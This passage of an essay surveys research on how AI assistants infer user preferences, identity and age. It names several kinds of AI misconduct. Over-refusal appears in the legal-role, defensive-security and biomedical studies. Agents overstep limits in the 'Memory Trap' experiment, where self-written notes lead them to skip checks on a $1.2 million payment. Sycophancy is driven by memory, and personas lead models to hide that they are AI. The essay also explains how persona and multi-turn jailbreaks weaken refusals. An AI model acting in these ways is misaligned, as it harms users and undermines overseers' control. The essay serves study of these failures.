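Most of these questions concern food, hobbies and travel, whereas Mara's inbox raises the question of how much she wants the assistant to do without checking. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) tests preferences of this kind. The researchers combined four memory systems with four models and found that none of the memory systems adapted reliably as a user's wishes changed. The paper also points out that someone may want different levels of autonomy for work and personal matters. Mara's impatience during two months of work on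 a novel is therefore poor evidence about her email, even if the assistant has read her impatience correctly.

Sometimes there is no settled preference to infer. Mara, for example, may not know whether she likes harsh criticism until she has had some. *Beyond expert users* (2026) studied users who work out what they want while choosing. Five models were good at finding a suitable item when given the user's full preferences, but none could recover those preferences through conversation. GPT-5.2 was 57.0% accurate when clarifying questions could bring out everything that mattered, and 27.7% accurate when some of it emerged only in other ways.

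### Knowing when a preference does not apply

An assistant can have accurate information about a user's preferences and still be wrong to act on it. Yoon and colleagues tested this with formal letters to recipients such as tax officials, banks and landlords' screening companies. Their users had preferences such as a humorous tone, emoji or a nickname, and human annotators decided which preferences suited which letters. The researchers then used a second model to check which preferences appeared in each letter. One letter explained a user's rental history in the style of a comedian, calling it "about as empty as a salad bar at a donut convention".

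The researchers counted how often each model applied the preferences that suited the letter and how often it applied those that didn't. They then repeated the test with an instruction to leave out anything inappropriate:

| Model | Suitable preferences applied | Unsuitable preferences applied | Unsuitable, after the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.7% | 86.5% | 12.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 87.6% | 61.2% | 40.7% |
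| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87.9% | 53.0% | 14.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 87.3% | 41.0% | 21.5% |

The instruction had little effect on the use of suitable preferences, since each model still applied at least 84% of them. Much of the failure therefore seems to come from models treating a stored preference as an order, which a developer can partly correct. Extra reasoning did not help, as it made models apply more of both the suitable and the unsuitable preferences.

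Formal letters are an easy case, however, because the researchers kept only those where the right answer was clear. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) tested more everyday requests, such as a user who likes music with a strong rhythm asking for something to fall asleep to. People recognised that a preference was irrelevant 86% of the time, while four models did so between 6% and 38% of the time, although they had been told to consider whether it applied. Feng and colleagues conclude that more capable models are worse at this. The results for their three large models fit that conclusion, with GPT-5 at 12%, but the smallest model did worst of all.

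*PairPref* (2026) better isolates the ability to tell when a preference applies. Each of its test pairs has the same preference and request but a different situation, so that the preference should guide only one of the two answers. When eight models wrote their own replies, they applied the preference in both situations in 71% to 92% of pairs.

Researchers call the general problem over-personalisation. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) divides it into bringing up irrelevant facts about the user, repeating the same facts, and agreeing with her too readily. In its tests, adding memory lowered models' scores by 26% to 61%. More elaborate memory systems tended to lower scores more than simple retrieval did. This was partly because they returned memories even when none were relevant, and the models then gave those memories more than twice as much attention as they gave the question.

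Storing or retrieving fewer memories can keep irrelevant ones from affecting answers, but it also removes useful ones. Pulipaka and colleagues passed on only the memories that closely resembled the user's question. As they made this filter stricter, the share of cases in which irrelevant memories affected the answer fell from 50% to zero, but the share in which the model failed to make full use of a helpful memory rose from 20% to 97%. In *PersonaMem-v3*, replacing the full history with a written summary made Gemini 3.5 Flash more restrained and GPT-5.5 slightly less so. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) instead showed users replies that drew on memory in different ways, and used their judgements to teach a model when memory should shape an answer.

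Mara's question about the painkiller calls for this skill more than for a better guess about whether she hates lectures.

### Five ways to misread a user

**A one-off taken for a habit.** Mara said "skip the lecture" once. For *PersonaMem-v3*, Jiang and colleagues counted behaviour as a lasting preference only after the equivalent of 20 explicit signals, such as likes or saves, or about 100 implicit ones, such as lingering over a post. Those thresholds suit social media, where a tap takes almost no effort. One deliberate sentence to an assistant surely counts for more than one tap, but it is still only one sentence. *What a Memory Preview Cannot Tell You* (2026) describes a memory editor with a stricter rule, under which a one-off choice can inform later recommendations, but only an explicit statement can count as a lasting preference, and only for the task it was about.

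Assistants sometimes rely on preferences that are out of date. *PersonaMem-v3* includes preferences that expire, and even the best system relied on the outdated one in 25.7% of cases. A commercial memory product that looks up stored facts resembling the question did so in 51.4%. Retrieval by resemblance is prone to this error because a fact can still resemble the question after it has expired. For example, a user's plan to take a cruise in March still resembles a question about holidays in May, when the user may already be home.

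An assistant can mistake someone else's preferences for the user's, because people share accounts and paste in messages from friends. In *PersonaMem-v2*, models were right about users' own preferences 42.1% of the time on average, but only 17.5% of the time when they had to tell other people's preferences from the user's. Results varied widely between models. The test conversations contained clues about whose preference it was, but real ones may not. If a teenager uses a parent's account to ask about homework, the assistant may see only a change of subject.

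**An assistant can mistake a mood for a preference.** Someone who scrolls past a post may dislike it or may just be in a hurry, so Jiang and colleagues looked for repeated patterns and drew no conclusion from a single skip. This safeguard is weaker when a mood lasts. Two months of curt messages could reflect how Mara always likes to communicate, or pressure from a deadline in the ninth week.

**Assistants can mistake fiction for the author's wishes.** Users sometimes write things they don't mean, to test a model or imagine a situation. *PersonaMem-v2* includes such cases because chatbots tend to mistake them for facts about the user. If Mara, a novelist, writes gangsters who despise doctors, an assistant can't infer from this whether she wants medical advice. Conversely, Pulipaka and colleagues found models attributing the user's characteristics to other people in the question, so an assistant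 might give Mara's allergies to her detective.

A user who gets an unwanted cruise recommendation can say that she has already been on that cruise. But if the assistant concludes from Mara's gangsters that Mara distrusts doctors, and stops mentioning doctors without telling her, she sees nothing to correct.

### Personal context and agreement

Knowing more about a user can also make an assistant agree with her more. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain and Park, 2025) compared models' answers with and without context from two weeks of real conversations by 38 users. Agreement tended to rise with this context, and it rose most when the models had a memory profile of the user. For Gemini 2.5 Pro the increase was 45%. Some models became more agreeable even when the context was synthetic, so part of the effect may not depend on knowing the user.

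Jain and Park also measured how far answers reflected the user's own point of view. This increased only when a model could infer the user's views accurately. Better inference therefore has a drawback, because a model that correctly judges Mara's politics can tailor its answers to them.

Pulipaka and colleagues report the highest failure rates. They gave 18 models a set of memories that included the user's beliefs or self-image, then asked a question that called for a neutral answer. The median model deferred to the memories in about 97% of cases, and the best, GPT-5.2, in 59%. These figures overstate how often models fail in ordinary use, because the researchers searched for combinations of memory and question that made models fail, and counted a case as a failure if any of three attempts failed. But failures fell substantially when they removed the memories, so the memories did contribute.

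Hu and colleagues found a similar effect with a simpler comparison. GPT-4o-mini's score for resisting users' false statements fell from 81 out of 100 without memory to 38.6 with basic retrieval from past conversations.

If Mara asks for feedback on a chapter and the assistant's memory records that she is proud of her dialogue, the assistant may praise the dialogue for that reason, whether or not it is good.

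### Apparent identity

Inference errors affect some users more than others. In *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (Li, Chen and Saphra, 2024), researchers gave ChatGPT the same requests from users who introduced themselves differently. How often it refused varied with the user's apparent age, gender, ethnicity and politics, and even with the American football team the user supported. ChatGPT refused Los Angeles Chargers fans 5% more often than Philadelphia Eagles fans when they asked for censored information, and 10% more often when they made left-leaning political requests.

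Some of this followed a crude logic. Dallas Cowboys fans, who are among the most conservative in the league, got much the same treatment as users who said they were conservative. The Chargers result is harder to explain, and may reflect the team's city, its fans or just its name.

ChatGPT has changed a great deal since 2024, so these numbers do not describe it today. But later work shows that models still rely on who a user seems to be. Examples include the stereotyping in *PersonaMem-v2* and the gap Flathers and colleagues found between what models recommended to clinicians and to patients.

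A single system can also be more accurate for some users than for others. In Chen and colleagues' study, the model's inferences about its users were right 70.4% of the time for men and 58.6% for women, averaged over whole conversations. The study had only 19 participants, so that gap might be due to chance. Several women, though, got fuller answers after setting their gender to male on the dashboard. One said it made her sad that the settings for a better answer "didn't actually match my profile".

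All this is a strong reason not to grant permissions based on who a user appears to be. If an assistant gives franker drug information to people who write like doctors, a doctor who types casually on her phone will get the cautious version, while a patient who has picked up medical vocabulary will get the frank one. People can also imitate a doctor's style on purpose. Greater accuracy would mean fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones would still mostly affect people who don't write the way their profession is expected to.

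A stated identity can be false, just as an inferred one can, but the user knows what she said and can correct it. When an assistant relies on inference, two people with the same qualifications and the same question may get different answers, and neither will know why. If the assistant needs to know whether a user is a pharmacist, asking her is more reliable than guessing from her vocabulary.

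## Personas and accumulated context that weaken refusals

When an assistant misjudges what a user likes, it usually gives her a worse answer. The mistake is more serious when it treats something in the context as permission for content or actions that nobody has authorized. Researchers have mostly studied this through refusals, where a model declines a request because the answer could help someone do harm. Context can weaken refusals even though many of them enforce fixed limits, which ought to be harder to shift than a default like polite feedback.

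Personas and accumulated context can weaken an assistant's refusals in three ways. A user may ask the assistant to play a character. She may present herself as, for example, a doctor or a well-meaning friend. Or the conversation and the assistant's memories may build up until a request looks more acceptable than it would alone.

### Characters the assistant plays

A jailbreak is an attempt to get a model past its restrictions. *Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation* (Shah et al., 2023) describes jailbreaks that instruct models to take on personas likely to comply with harmful requests. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher et al., 2026) later tested three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, on 1,100 combinations of persona and question from the earlier paper's dataset. The models gave harmful answers between 0.5% and 4.5%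 of the time with the question alone, and between 65.3% and 88.5% of the time with the persona added.

Those personas were jailbreaks, and none of the three models was a frontier model. Ordinary fictional characters have a more mixed effect. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) had seven models play eight characters, including HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat. They then asked harmless and harmful questions with similar wording, such as how to kill a Python script and how to kill a neighbour. At the start of a conversation, models in character were worse at telling the two apart than models without one, answering more of the harmful questions and refusing more of the harmless ones.

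A persona can also make a model stricter. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026), giving a model the role of a safety monitor raised the share of attacks it refused on one benchmark from 53.2% to 70.9%. But in the simulated psychology experiments of *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), both personas tested sharply reduced refusals. The researchers could not tell whether any assigned role would have had the same effect.

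Roles also affect other defaults. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025) reports that models acknowledged being an AI in more than 99% of answers to questions about their expertise when they had no assigned role, but in 36.2% when they had a professional one. An operator who asks for a financial adviser has indicated how the assistant should sound, but hasn't necessarily agreed to let it pass for a human.

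### Identities the user presents

How a model represents its user can also change what it discloses. In *Who's asking?*, Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 2 13B a hundred requests, most of them harmful, reworded to look less harmful. The model answered 39% of them. The researchers then tried to change how the model represented the user, by adding statements in which the user described herself or by altering the model's activations.

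Most of the self-descriptions that had an effect made the model answer less often. Only users who described themselves as curious got significantly more answers. The researchers suggest that the model was sceptical of people who praised their own character. Altering the model's activations had larger effects. When the altered model represented the user as unselfish, it answered 52% of the requests. Some of these changes also led it to interpret dangerous requests more charitably.

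So a model may be better at discounting a claim about the user than at discounting its own impression of her. This matters for inferred preferences, because nothing marks an impression as something the user might have made up. But Llama 2 is an old model. Users also cannot edit a model's activations by chatting with it, so the experiment does not show that ordinary conversation can change the model's impression of a user as much as editing the activations did.

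Claims of expertise have had inconsistent effects in newer studies. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, asked five open models 50 harmless questions about safety, such as why nobody should mix bleach and ammonia. They had predicted that the models would give fewer caveats to users who claimed to be physicians or pharmacology researchers, but found no such reduction.

Stating a legitimate role sometimes makes a model less helpful. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open models on harmless requests that touched on violence, sex or crime. Saying that the user was a defence lawyer or worked for a supreme court generally raised refusals by a factor of 2 to 20, although one model hardly refused anything with or without a stated role. On real paragraphs from Swiss criminal judgments, the supreme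 court role raised Llama 3.1's refusals in English from 18.8% to 69.0%.

Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, found something similar in 2,390 requests from students defending computer systems in a competition. The models, which dated from 2024, refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned the students' authorisation and 11.6% of the others. Removing the mention from the same requests lowered refusals to 13.7%. Students may also have mentioned authorisation more often when a request was sensitive, which could explain the remaining gap. The researchers suspect that the models had learned to associate claims of authorisation with jailbreaks.

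Yet in both Flathers and colleagues' study and *IatroBench*, models gave clinicians treatment advice that they often withheld from patients. The same kind of claim can therefore lead a model to answer in one setting and refuse in another. The model hasn't verified the claim in either case, and a real doctor usually has no good way to prove it in an ordinary chat.

### Long conversations

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledges that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges. As a conversation grows, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT correctly suggests a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages it might give an answer that its safeguards should prevent.

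A week later, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* announced plans to send sensitive conversations to its reasoning models. The Decoder later reported OpenAI's figure of more than 95% reliability for an updated model in long, challenging conversations. But earlier messages may contain evidence that somebody is in danger, so a developer can't solve the problem by having the model ignore them. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes updates that use such evidence to recognise a risk as it emerges. Accumulated context should make the assistant more careful in those cases.

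Deliberate attacks over many messages can greatly weaken refusals. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), nearly all of the assistant's answers were safe at the start, but only about 45% were safe eleven steps in. Later in the longer conversations, the messages on the user's side became less openly harmful, but the assistant's answers did not become correspondingly safer. One possible reason is that its earlier concessions were still in the context and made further ones more likely. The researchers caution that innocent-looking messages may still have served a harmful aim, so accumulated context may not be the only cause.

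Long conversations can change a model's manner without anyone attacking it. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models from ten organisations for persona changes during long coding sessions. Some changed almost immediately, others after dozens of steps, and one hardly changed. The changes mostly affected how the models described themselves and their register, so they are weaker evidence about refusals.

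By contrast, Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that over more than 100 rounds, their models gradually lost the characters they were playing and behaved more like the ordinary assistant. They also refused more of the harmful questions, approaching the rate of models that had never played a character. Conversation length alone therefore doesn't always weaken refusals. What the user keeps asking for probably matters, as does whether the assistant has already begun to give it.

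### Memories that make a request look innocent

Memory can carry this effect into a new conversation. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared five models' answers to the same harmful requests with and without memories of a user's everyday life. The memories were harmless, and nobody had planted them to mislead the models. The study paired each model with five memory systems, and harmful answers increased in every combination.

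With memory, the rate of harmful answers rose by between 15.8% and 243.7% in relative terms. GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 14.5% of the requests without memory and to between 24.5% and 29.3% with it. DeepSeek V3.2 had the largest increase, from 9.0% to 30.9% with one of the memory systems.

In the researchers' example, a model refuses a harmful request when it has no memory of the user. With memories of her hiking trips, it treats the same request as a question about campfires and answers it. Memories increased harmful answers most when their subject was close to that of the request. The researchers tested this by adding conversations about a single theme, such as illness or money trouble. Harmful answers rose mainly in the matching categories and stayed level or fell in others, which a larger amount of memory would not explain.

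The effect also varied between users. When the researchers worded harmful requests to suit each user's life, the increase was greatest for a simulated user who had lost people close to her and relied on the assistant emotionally, and small for one who mostly discussed his daily routine. A long, intimate history may make an assistant useful to someone, but it also gives the assistant more material for an innocent explanation of a harmful request.

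A simple reminder reduced GPT-4o-mini's harmful answers by about 27% on average across three memory systems. Before the model answered, the system looked for memories that might make a request seem legitimate and told the model not to use them to excuse the request. The model used memories about as well as before with two of the memory systems, but noticeably worse with the third.

### Permission that spreads from one task to another

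In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a user has given permission for something small, whereas the user in Guo and colleagues' experiments had never given any. They had models act as agents and do a minor coding chore, such as deleting an old to-do file. When the agent asked for confirmation, the user told it to stop asking. The agent then finished the chore and wrote itself a note for later.

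In a new session, the agent had the note and a task with much higher stakes. One agent sent a $1.2 million payment run to an account that nobody had verified. Without memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 skipped a necessary check less than 1% of the time. With their own notes, Sonnet skipped one in 66% to 81% of cases and Opus in 35% to 58%, depending on the kind of task. The chores had all involved code, but the notes had much the same effect on tasks from everyday life.

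A judge model rated 93% of the agents' 599 notes as recording a broader permission than the user had given. In one note, an agent wrote that the user did not want to confirm actions such as deletions, and added the instruction to "just proceed". Even with the full transcript instead of a note, the agents skipped the check in 10% to 60% of cases. Better notes would therefore help, but a model can also read too much into an accurate record.

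The researchers designed these tasks to expose the failure, so the figures don't measure how often it happens in ordinary use. Still, the experiment closely resembles the case of Mara's inbox, and "skip the lecture" is a much vaguer instruction than "stop asking me to confirm".

Liang and colleagues found a similar problem with feedback. Some of their users described a setback caused by uncritical feedback, such as a failed exam, and the models made notes about it. With these notes, Opus 4.7 asserted flaws in about 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%. Notes from users who had asked for kindness had the opposite effect. Sonnet 4.6 chose the user's weaker poem over a better one 55% of the time, up from 21%. A remembered request about tone can therefore change a model's verdict, as the brutal instruction did in Balani and Panda's experiment.

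### Drift from the trained character

One proposed explanation for weakened refusals is that a model has drifted from the character its developer trained it to play. Lu and colleagues looked for that character in the activations of Gemma, Qwen and Llama. They had each model answer 240 questions in 275 roles, such as consultant, jester and ghost, and also as its ordinary self.

The researchers averaged the activations for each role. In all three models, the main difference between roles ran from fantastical characters to roles like reviewer and consultant, with the default assistant close to the second group. They drew a line from the average of all the roles to the default assistant and called it the Assistant Axis. A model's position on this axis measures how closely its current activations resemble those of the default assistant.

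To see what moves a model along the axis, researchers had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. Help with coding and writing kept the models near the assistant end. Conversations that resembled therapy, or that explored whether AI systems are conscious, moved them away from it. In one such conversation, Llama ended up encouraging a simulated user who was hinting at suicide.

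Models that were further from the assistant end tended to give more harmful answers to a later question, but the correlation was moderate, between 0.39 and 0.52. The character also mattered. Models playing demons gave more harmful answers than models playing angels, though both characters were about equally far from the assistant. Leaving the assistant character seems to make harmful behaviour possible but not inevitable.

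The researchers then stopped the models from moving too far, using a method they call activation capping. It replaces the activations *h* at a given layer of the model with

*h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − τ, 0)

*v* is the Assistant Axis, treated as a direction of length one, ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the model's current position along it, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If the model is above τ, the minimum is zero and nothing changes. If it is below, the formula raises its position to τ and does not change the rest of its activations.

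With the best settings, capping reduced harmful answers to the persona jailbreaks by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama. It did not lower their scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence, but none of these tests measured fiction writing. Requests for a particular authorial voice were among the messages that moved models away from the assistant persona, so capping might make a novelist's characters duller.

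*Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) provides separate evidence that refusals depend on a model's persona. Shifting a model's activations towards a compliant persona largely suppressed its refusals. Removing that persona from later stages of processing restored them in at least one model, while removing a random component did not.

Gradual drift only partly explains this, because Lu and colleagues found that a model's position depended mostly on the latest message. When Qwen was playing a criminal, a series of ordinary practical questions brought it back to its usual range, and it then refused the next harmful request about half the time. This fits Luz de Araujo and colleagues' finding that models play assigned characters less consistently as a conversation goes on.

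Guo and colleagues' results suggest another mechanism. After Qwen3-8B retrieved memories about the user, its activations for harmful requests resembled those for harmless ones. The model may have kept its helpful assistant persona but misclassified the requests. In that case, reminding the model how to use memories seems a more direct remedy than limiting drift from that persona.

### Legitimate fiction and expert questions

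Most of these experiments begin with a harmful request, so they measure how often a model fails after receiving one, not how often people who enjoy role-play or have become friendly with an assistant make such requests. If one in 10,000 people who ask for a villain wants dangerous instructions, a jailbreak that works 88% of the time makes that person a serious concern, but the other 9,999 people only want a villain.

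The experiments show that users can supply a character, a profession or a friendly conversation history with almost no effort, and that models often give these cues too much weight. An assistant shouldn't treat them as permission for dangerous content. It can still play a villain. If one of Mara's gangsters poisons a rival, the assistant can make the gangster frightening without including a working recipe for the poison.

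Models are often too cautious when playing villains. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) ranked models by how well they played villains and found that general chatbot ability was a poor predictor of this skill. GLM-4.6 ranked first at playing villains but only tenth in the general ranking. The researchers suggest that the skills needed for helpful, harmless conversation may conflict with those needed to play a convincing antagonist.

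Models can refuse expert questions more often. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) tested the model on eight sets of medical and biological questions. In six of the sets, Fable 5 refused between 8.0% and 99.4% of the questions. Two earlier Claude models and GPT-5 refused almost none of the text questions. On a set based on US medical licensing exams, Fable 5 refused 17.4% of the questions, and most of the questions it missed were ones that all three other models answered correctly.

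The refusal rate was highest for diagnosing rare diseases, where the original prompt described the model as a tool for helping a specialist physician. Without that description, Fable 5 still refused 90.7% of the previously refused questions, so the professional setting was not the main cause. Nearly all the refusals in that set contained no text, which suggests that a filter blocked the question before the model wrote anything. A persona may be less likely to get past such a filter, but a good reason for asking also has little effect on it.

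Refusing more often does not make a model better at recognising danger. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 141 biology research requests, in groups of three that described similar tasks with different levels of risk. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. Grok 4.20 was best at distinguishing the levels of risk but ranked seventh in how often it refused. Claude Opus 4.7 was much worse than earlier versions at distinguishing them, and no better at detecting the most dangerous requests.

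## Age, where an inference can outrank a statement

A user's claim to be an adult, like a claim to be a doctor, is hard to check in a chat, and children have an obvious reason to lie about their age. Suppose a 15-year-old enters 1990 as her birth year when she signs up, then spends two months asking about her chemistry homework. The assistant can only infer her age from those questions, but they are probably better evidence than the birth year she gave.

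An assistant may trust its inference about a user's age over the user's own statement without breaking OpenAI's rule that an inferred preference must never override an explicit instruction, because age is not a preference. When Mara says that she wants blunt criticism, she is the authority on what she wants, and by saying so she permits the assistant to act on it. But saying "I'm 25" doesn't make it true, so an assistant may weigh that claim against other evidence, as a barman would.

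Age is a matter of eligibility: a fact about the user that determines what she may have, whether or not she wants it.

### How ChatGPT estimates age

OpenAI began rolling out age prediction on ChatGPT's consumer plans in January 2026. *Our approach to age prediction* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a model that uses how long an account has existed, when the user is usually active, how they use the account over time, and the age they gave. OpenAI's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also lists the general topics the user talks about. The stated age is therefore one of several signals, and the others can outweigh it.

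In August 2026, OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT with extra protections, and ChatGPT moves a user into it if the model estimates that she is under 18. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) explains that anyone who gives her age as 13 to 17 is also moved automatically. OpenAI therefore accepts a claim that tightens the defaults but tests one that would loosen them. Anthropic has Claude treat requests in much the same way.

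When OpenAI is not confident about someone's age or has incomplete information, it applies the safer version, so an adult may get it by mistake. This version reduces graphic violence, depictions of self-harm, sexual, romantic or violent role play, dangerous viral challenges, and content that promotes unhealthy dieting. It also has no advertisements.

Age estimates can change, so an account that has been treated as an adult's for months may lose that status. The owner then gets an email and a prompt to verify her age through Persona, an outside company. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government identity document or, in Italy, possibly both. If it confirms that she is an adult, ChatGPT removes the protections and OpenAI stops predicting her age.

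In January, OpenAI promised that adults misjudged as minors would "always have a fast, simple way" to restore full access. On its current help page, OpenAI offers verification at any time only to adults whom a new age estimate has moved out of the adult version. It tells others to check whether their account has the option.

Age prediction can apparently loosen defaults too. According to the help page, an account leaves the teen version if a verified date of birth shows that the user has turned 18, or if ChatGPT "determines" that the user is an adult. OpenAI lists these separately, so the second presumably requires no document.

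### What the error rates would mean

OpenAI admits that its predictions are imperfect, but neither of these pages gives an error rate. The only available figure comes from a press report, The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*, which says that the system took minors for adults in roughly 12% of cases and that ChatGPT had 100 million underage users a week. At that rate, about 12 million minors a week would be treated as adults. The 12% figure dates from early 2026, and OpenAI may have improved the system since.

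The opposite error, mistaking adults for minors, matters just as much to the adults. Imagine 1,000 users, of whom 100 are minors. With a 12% error rate, the system catches 88 minors and misses 12. Suppose, for illustration, that it also misjudges 5% of the 900 adults, or 45 people. Then about a third of the 133 people in the teen version are adults. Of the 867 people treated as adults, all but 12 are adults.

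So the same system can be right about more than 98% of the people it treats as adults and still treat one minor in eight as an adult. A parent would care about the second figure, however good the first sounds. A developer can lower the second figure by demanding stronger evidence of adulthood, but that restricts more adults.

A developer that adjusts its system in response to complaints will tend to make it too lax. An adult who loses access to her own crime novel will object, but a 14-year-old who is mistakenly treated as an adult has no reason to report it.

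### Rules for users who may be minors

OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 to its Model Spec in December 2025, after showing them to outside experts, including the American Psychological Association. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) lists four commitments. The assistant should put teenagers' safety first, even when that conflicts with other goals. It should also encourage offline relationships and sources of help, avoid condescending to teenagers or treating them as adults, and set clear expectations.

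With teenagers, the assistant should take extra care over self-harm, sexualised role play, explicit content, dangerous activities and drugs, eating disorders, and requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret. If danger is imminent, it should urge the teenager to contact emergency services. For adults, by contrast, OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections* describes balancing safety, helpfulness and the user's autonomy. A stated wish therefore counts for less once the system has concluded that the user is a minor, and a 15-year-old's clear request for a gory scene does not entitle her to one.

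Identifying a teenager, however accurately, achieves little if the protections then fail. Common Sense Media, a group that campaigns on children's use of media, tested ChatGPT for Teens and published its results in October 2026. Bonifacic (2026), in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, reports failures in five key areas. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, reports that the promised safeguards were not working as OpenAI had described.

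Anthropic requires users of its own Claude app to be adults, but recognises that Claude may talk to minors anyway. Its constitution tells Claude to adjust its behaviour when there are explicit or implicit signs that a user is a minor, and to avoid unfounded assumptions about age based on indirect or inconclusive information. If a user mentions that her mother has to sign a form before the school trip, that is a fairly strong sign. Bad spelling and a fondness for cartoons are weak signs, since plenty of adults have both. The constitution leaves the cases in between to Claude's judgment. Claude may also have only one conversation to judge from, whereas ChatGPT's system can draw on months of use.

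### OpenAI's adult mode

OpenAI chose to estimate users' ages partly to give adults more freedom. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT produce erotica. OpenAI delayed it twice, then shelved it indefinitely in March 2026 (The Next Web, *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt*, 2026).

The objections concerned adults too, so even perfect age checks would not have answered them. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's advisory board on well-being had unanimously opposed the plan, and that one member feared a "sexy suicide coach". According to Android Authority, OpenAI wanted to study the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding.

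The latest report, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (September 2026), found that the project still had no launch date and that ChatGPT still restricted erotic content. Even if Mara proved her age, ChatGPT would not write her an explicit love scene, because OpenAI has not permitted it.

### Which evidence of age a regulator accepts

Ofcom, which enforces the UK's Online Safety Act, does not accept a user's word as proof of age. The Act obliges services that allow pornography to use "highly effective" age assurance. Ofcom's *Age assurance duties under the Online Safety Act* (2024) lists three methods that cannot meet that standard: self-declaration, payment methods open to people under 18, such as debit cards, and terms of service that forbid children to use the site.

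Seven methods can meet Ofcom's standard for age checks. Five rely mainly on records someone else has already checked: open banking, photo identification, mobile-network checks, credit cards and digital identity services. The other two estimate age from the user's face or email address. Ofcom therefore does not object to inference as such, but it requires any method to be accurate in the laboratory, robust in real use, reliable and fair.

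Ofcom also wants services that estimate age to set a "challenge age" above 18. If a service sets it at 25, someone who looks 30 passes at once, while someone who looks 21 has to provide further proof, such as a passport. Mistakes are most likely with people close to 18, so the margin lets fewer 17-year-olds through, although it inconveniences some young adults.

Ofcom is much more doubtful about inferring age from behaviour, which is how ChatGPT makes its first estimate. The method requires a child to use the service for some time first, so Ofcom ruled it out for pornography sites. It considered the method for services that children may use, but left it off the list for lack of evidence.

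Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) roughly tested four social media services' systems. It compared the number of users to whom each service applied its child protections with Ofcom's estimate of how many children used the service. In some cases the services' figures were consistently lower, which suggests that they were missing large numbers of children. Part of the gap may come from the method, because Ofcom's estimate included people who were not logged in, while the services mostly counted accounts.

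On the same day in July, Ofcom's *Age checks helping make online experiences safer for UK children* (2026) announced an investigation into TikTok and told social media companies that rely on behavioural inference to switch to a listed method without delay or prove that their own method works.

The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, supports a narrower use of such systems. According to Ofcom's summary of its view, a service may use them to find children under 13 who have got past a robust age check, if it can show that this is necessary, proportionate and effective. It should not use them to make up for a weak or missing check.

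Ofcom wrote its guidance for pornography sites and social media, and a chatbot's duties depend on what it offers. But Ofcom's reasoning about evidence also applies to ChatGPT. ChatGPT's estimate of a user's age from their behaviour can help identify a birth date that a child has made up, but it would be weak grounds for unlocking explicit content. The selfies and documents that Persona collects are much closer to what Ofcom accepts.

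### Being an adult and wanting adult content

An inference can concern the user's eligibility or her wishes, and it can tighten a default or loosen it:

| What the assistant infers | Tightening | Loosening |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | She seems to be under 18, so it tones down the gore | She seems to be an adult, so it stops toning down the gore |
| A wish | Criticism seems to upset her, so it softens its wording | She swears a lot, so it swears back |

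Age, in the top row, is the only case where an inference can properly outrank what the user has said. The assistant can still doubt a user who says that she is 25. But if she says that criticism doesn't upset her and that she wants it to be direct, the assistant should believe her, because the wording is hers to choose.

The two inferences in the top row need different amounts of evidence. An assistant may be right to tighten its defaults on an inference that contradicts the user's stated age, even one that is far from certain, provided that the user finds out and can quickly correct it. If the assistant wrongly loosens its defaults, it exposes a child to whatever they were blocking, and the mistake may go unnoticed. OpenAI's policy of using the safer version when in doubt follows from this difference.

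Suppose OpenAI had launched its adult mode and ChatGPT had correctly concluded that Mara is an adult. She asks for the love scene without saying how explicit it should be. Her age removes one reason for holding back, but it is hardly evidence of what she wants, because some adults would enjoy an explicit scene and others would hate one.

Her manuscript is evidence of what she wants, and it would count for more here than it does under the present rules. With her age established and OpenAI's permission given, the default would mainly serve her own comfort, at least if no real person appeared in the scene. Even so, a violent noir novel is only moderate evidence that its author wants explicit sex in chapter twelve, because many crime writers describe violence in detail but not sex.

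An adult mode would therefore need a switch as well as an age check. The check would establish that Mara may have explicit content, and she would turn on the switch if she wanted it. A developer that turned explicit content on for everyone who passed the check would be treating their age as a request for it.

### Adults wrongly restricted, and the price of proof

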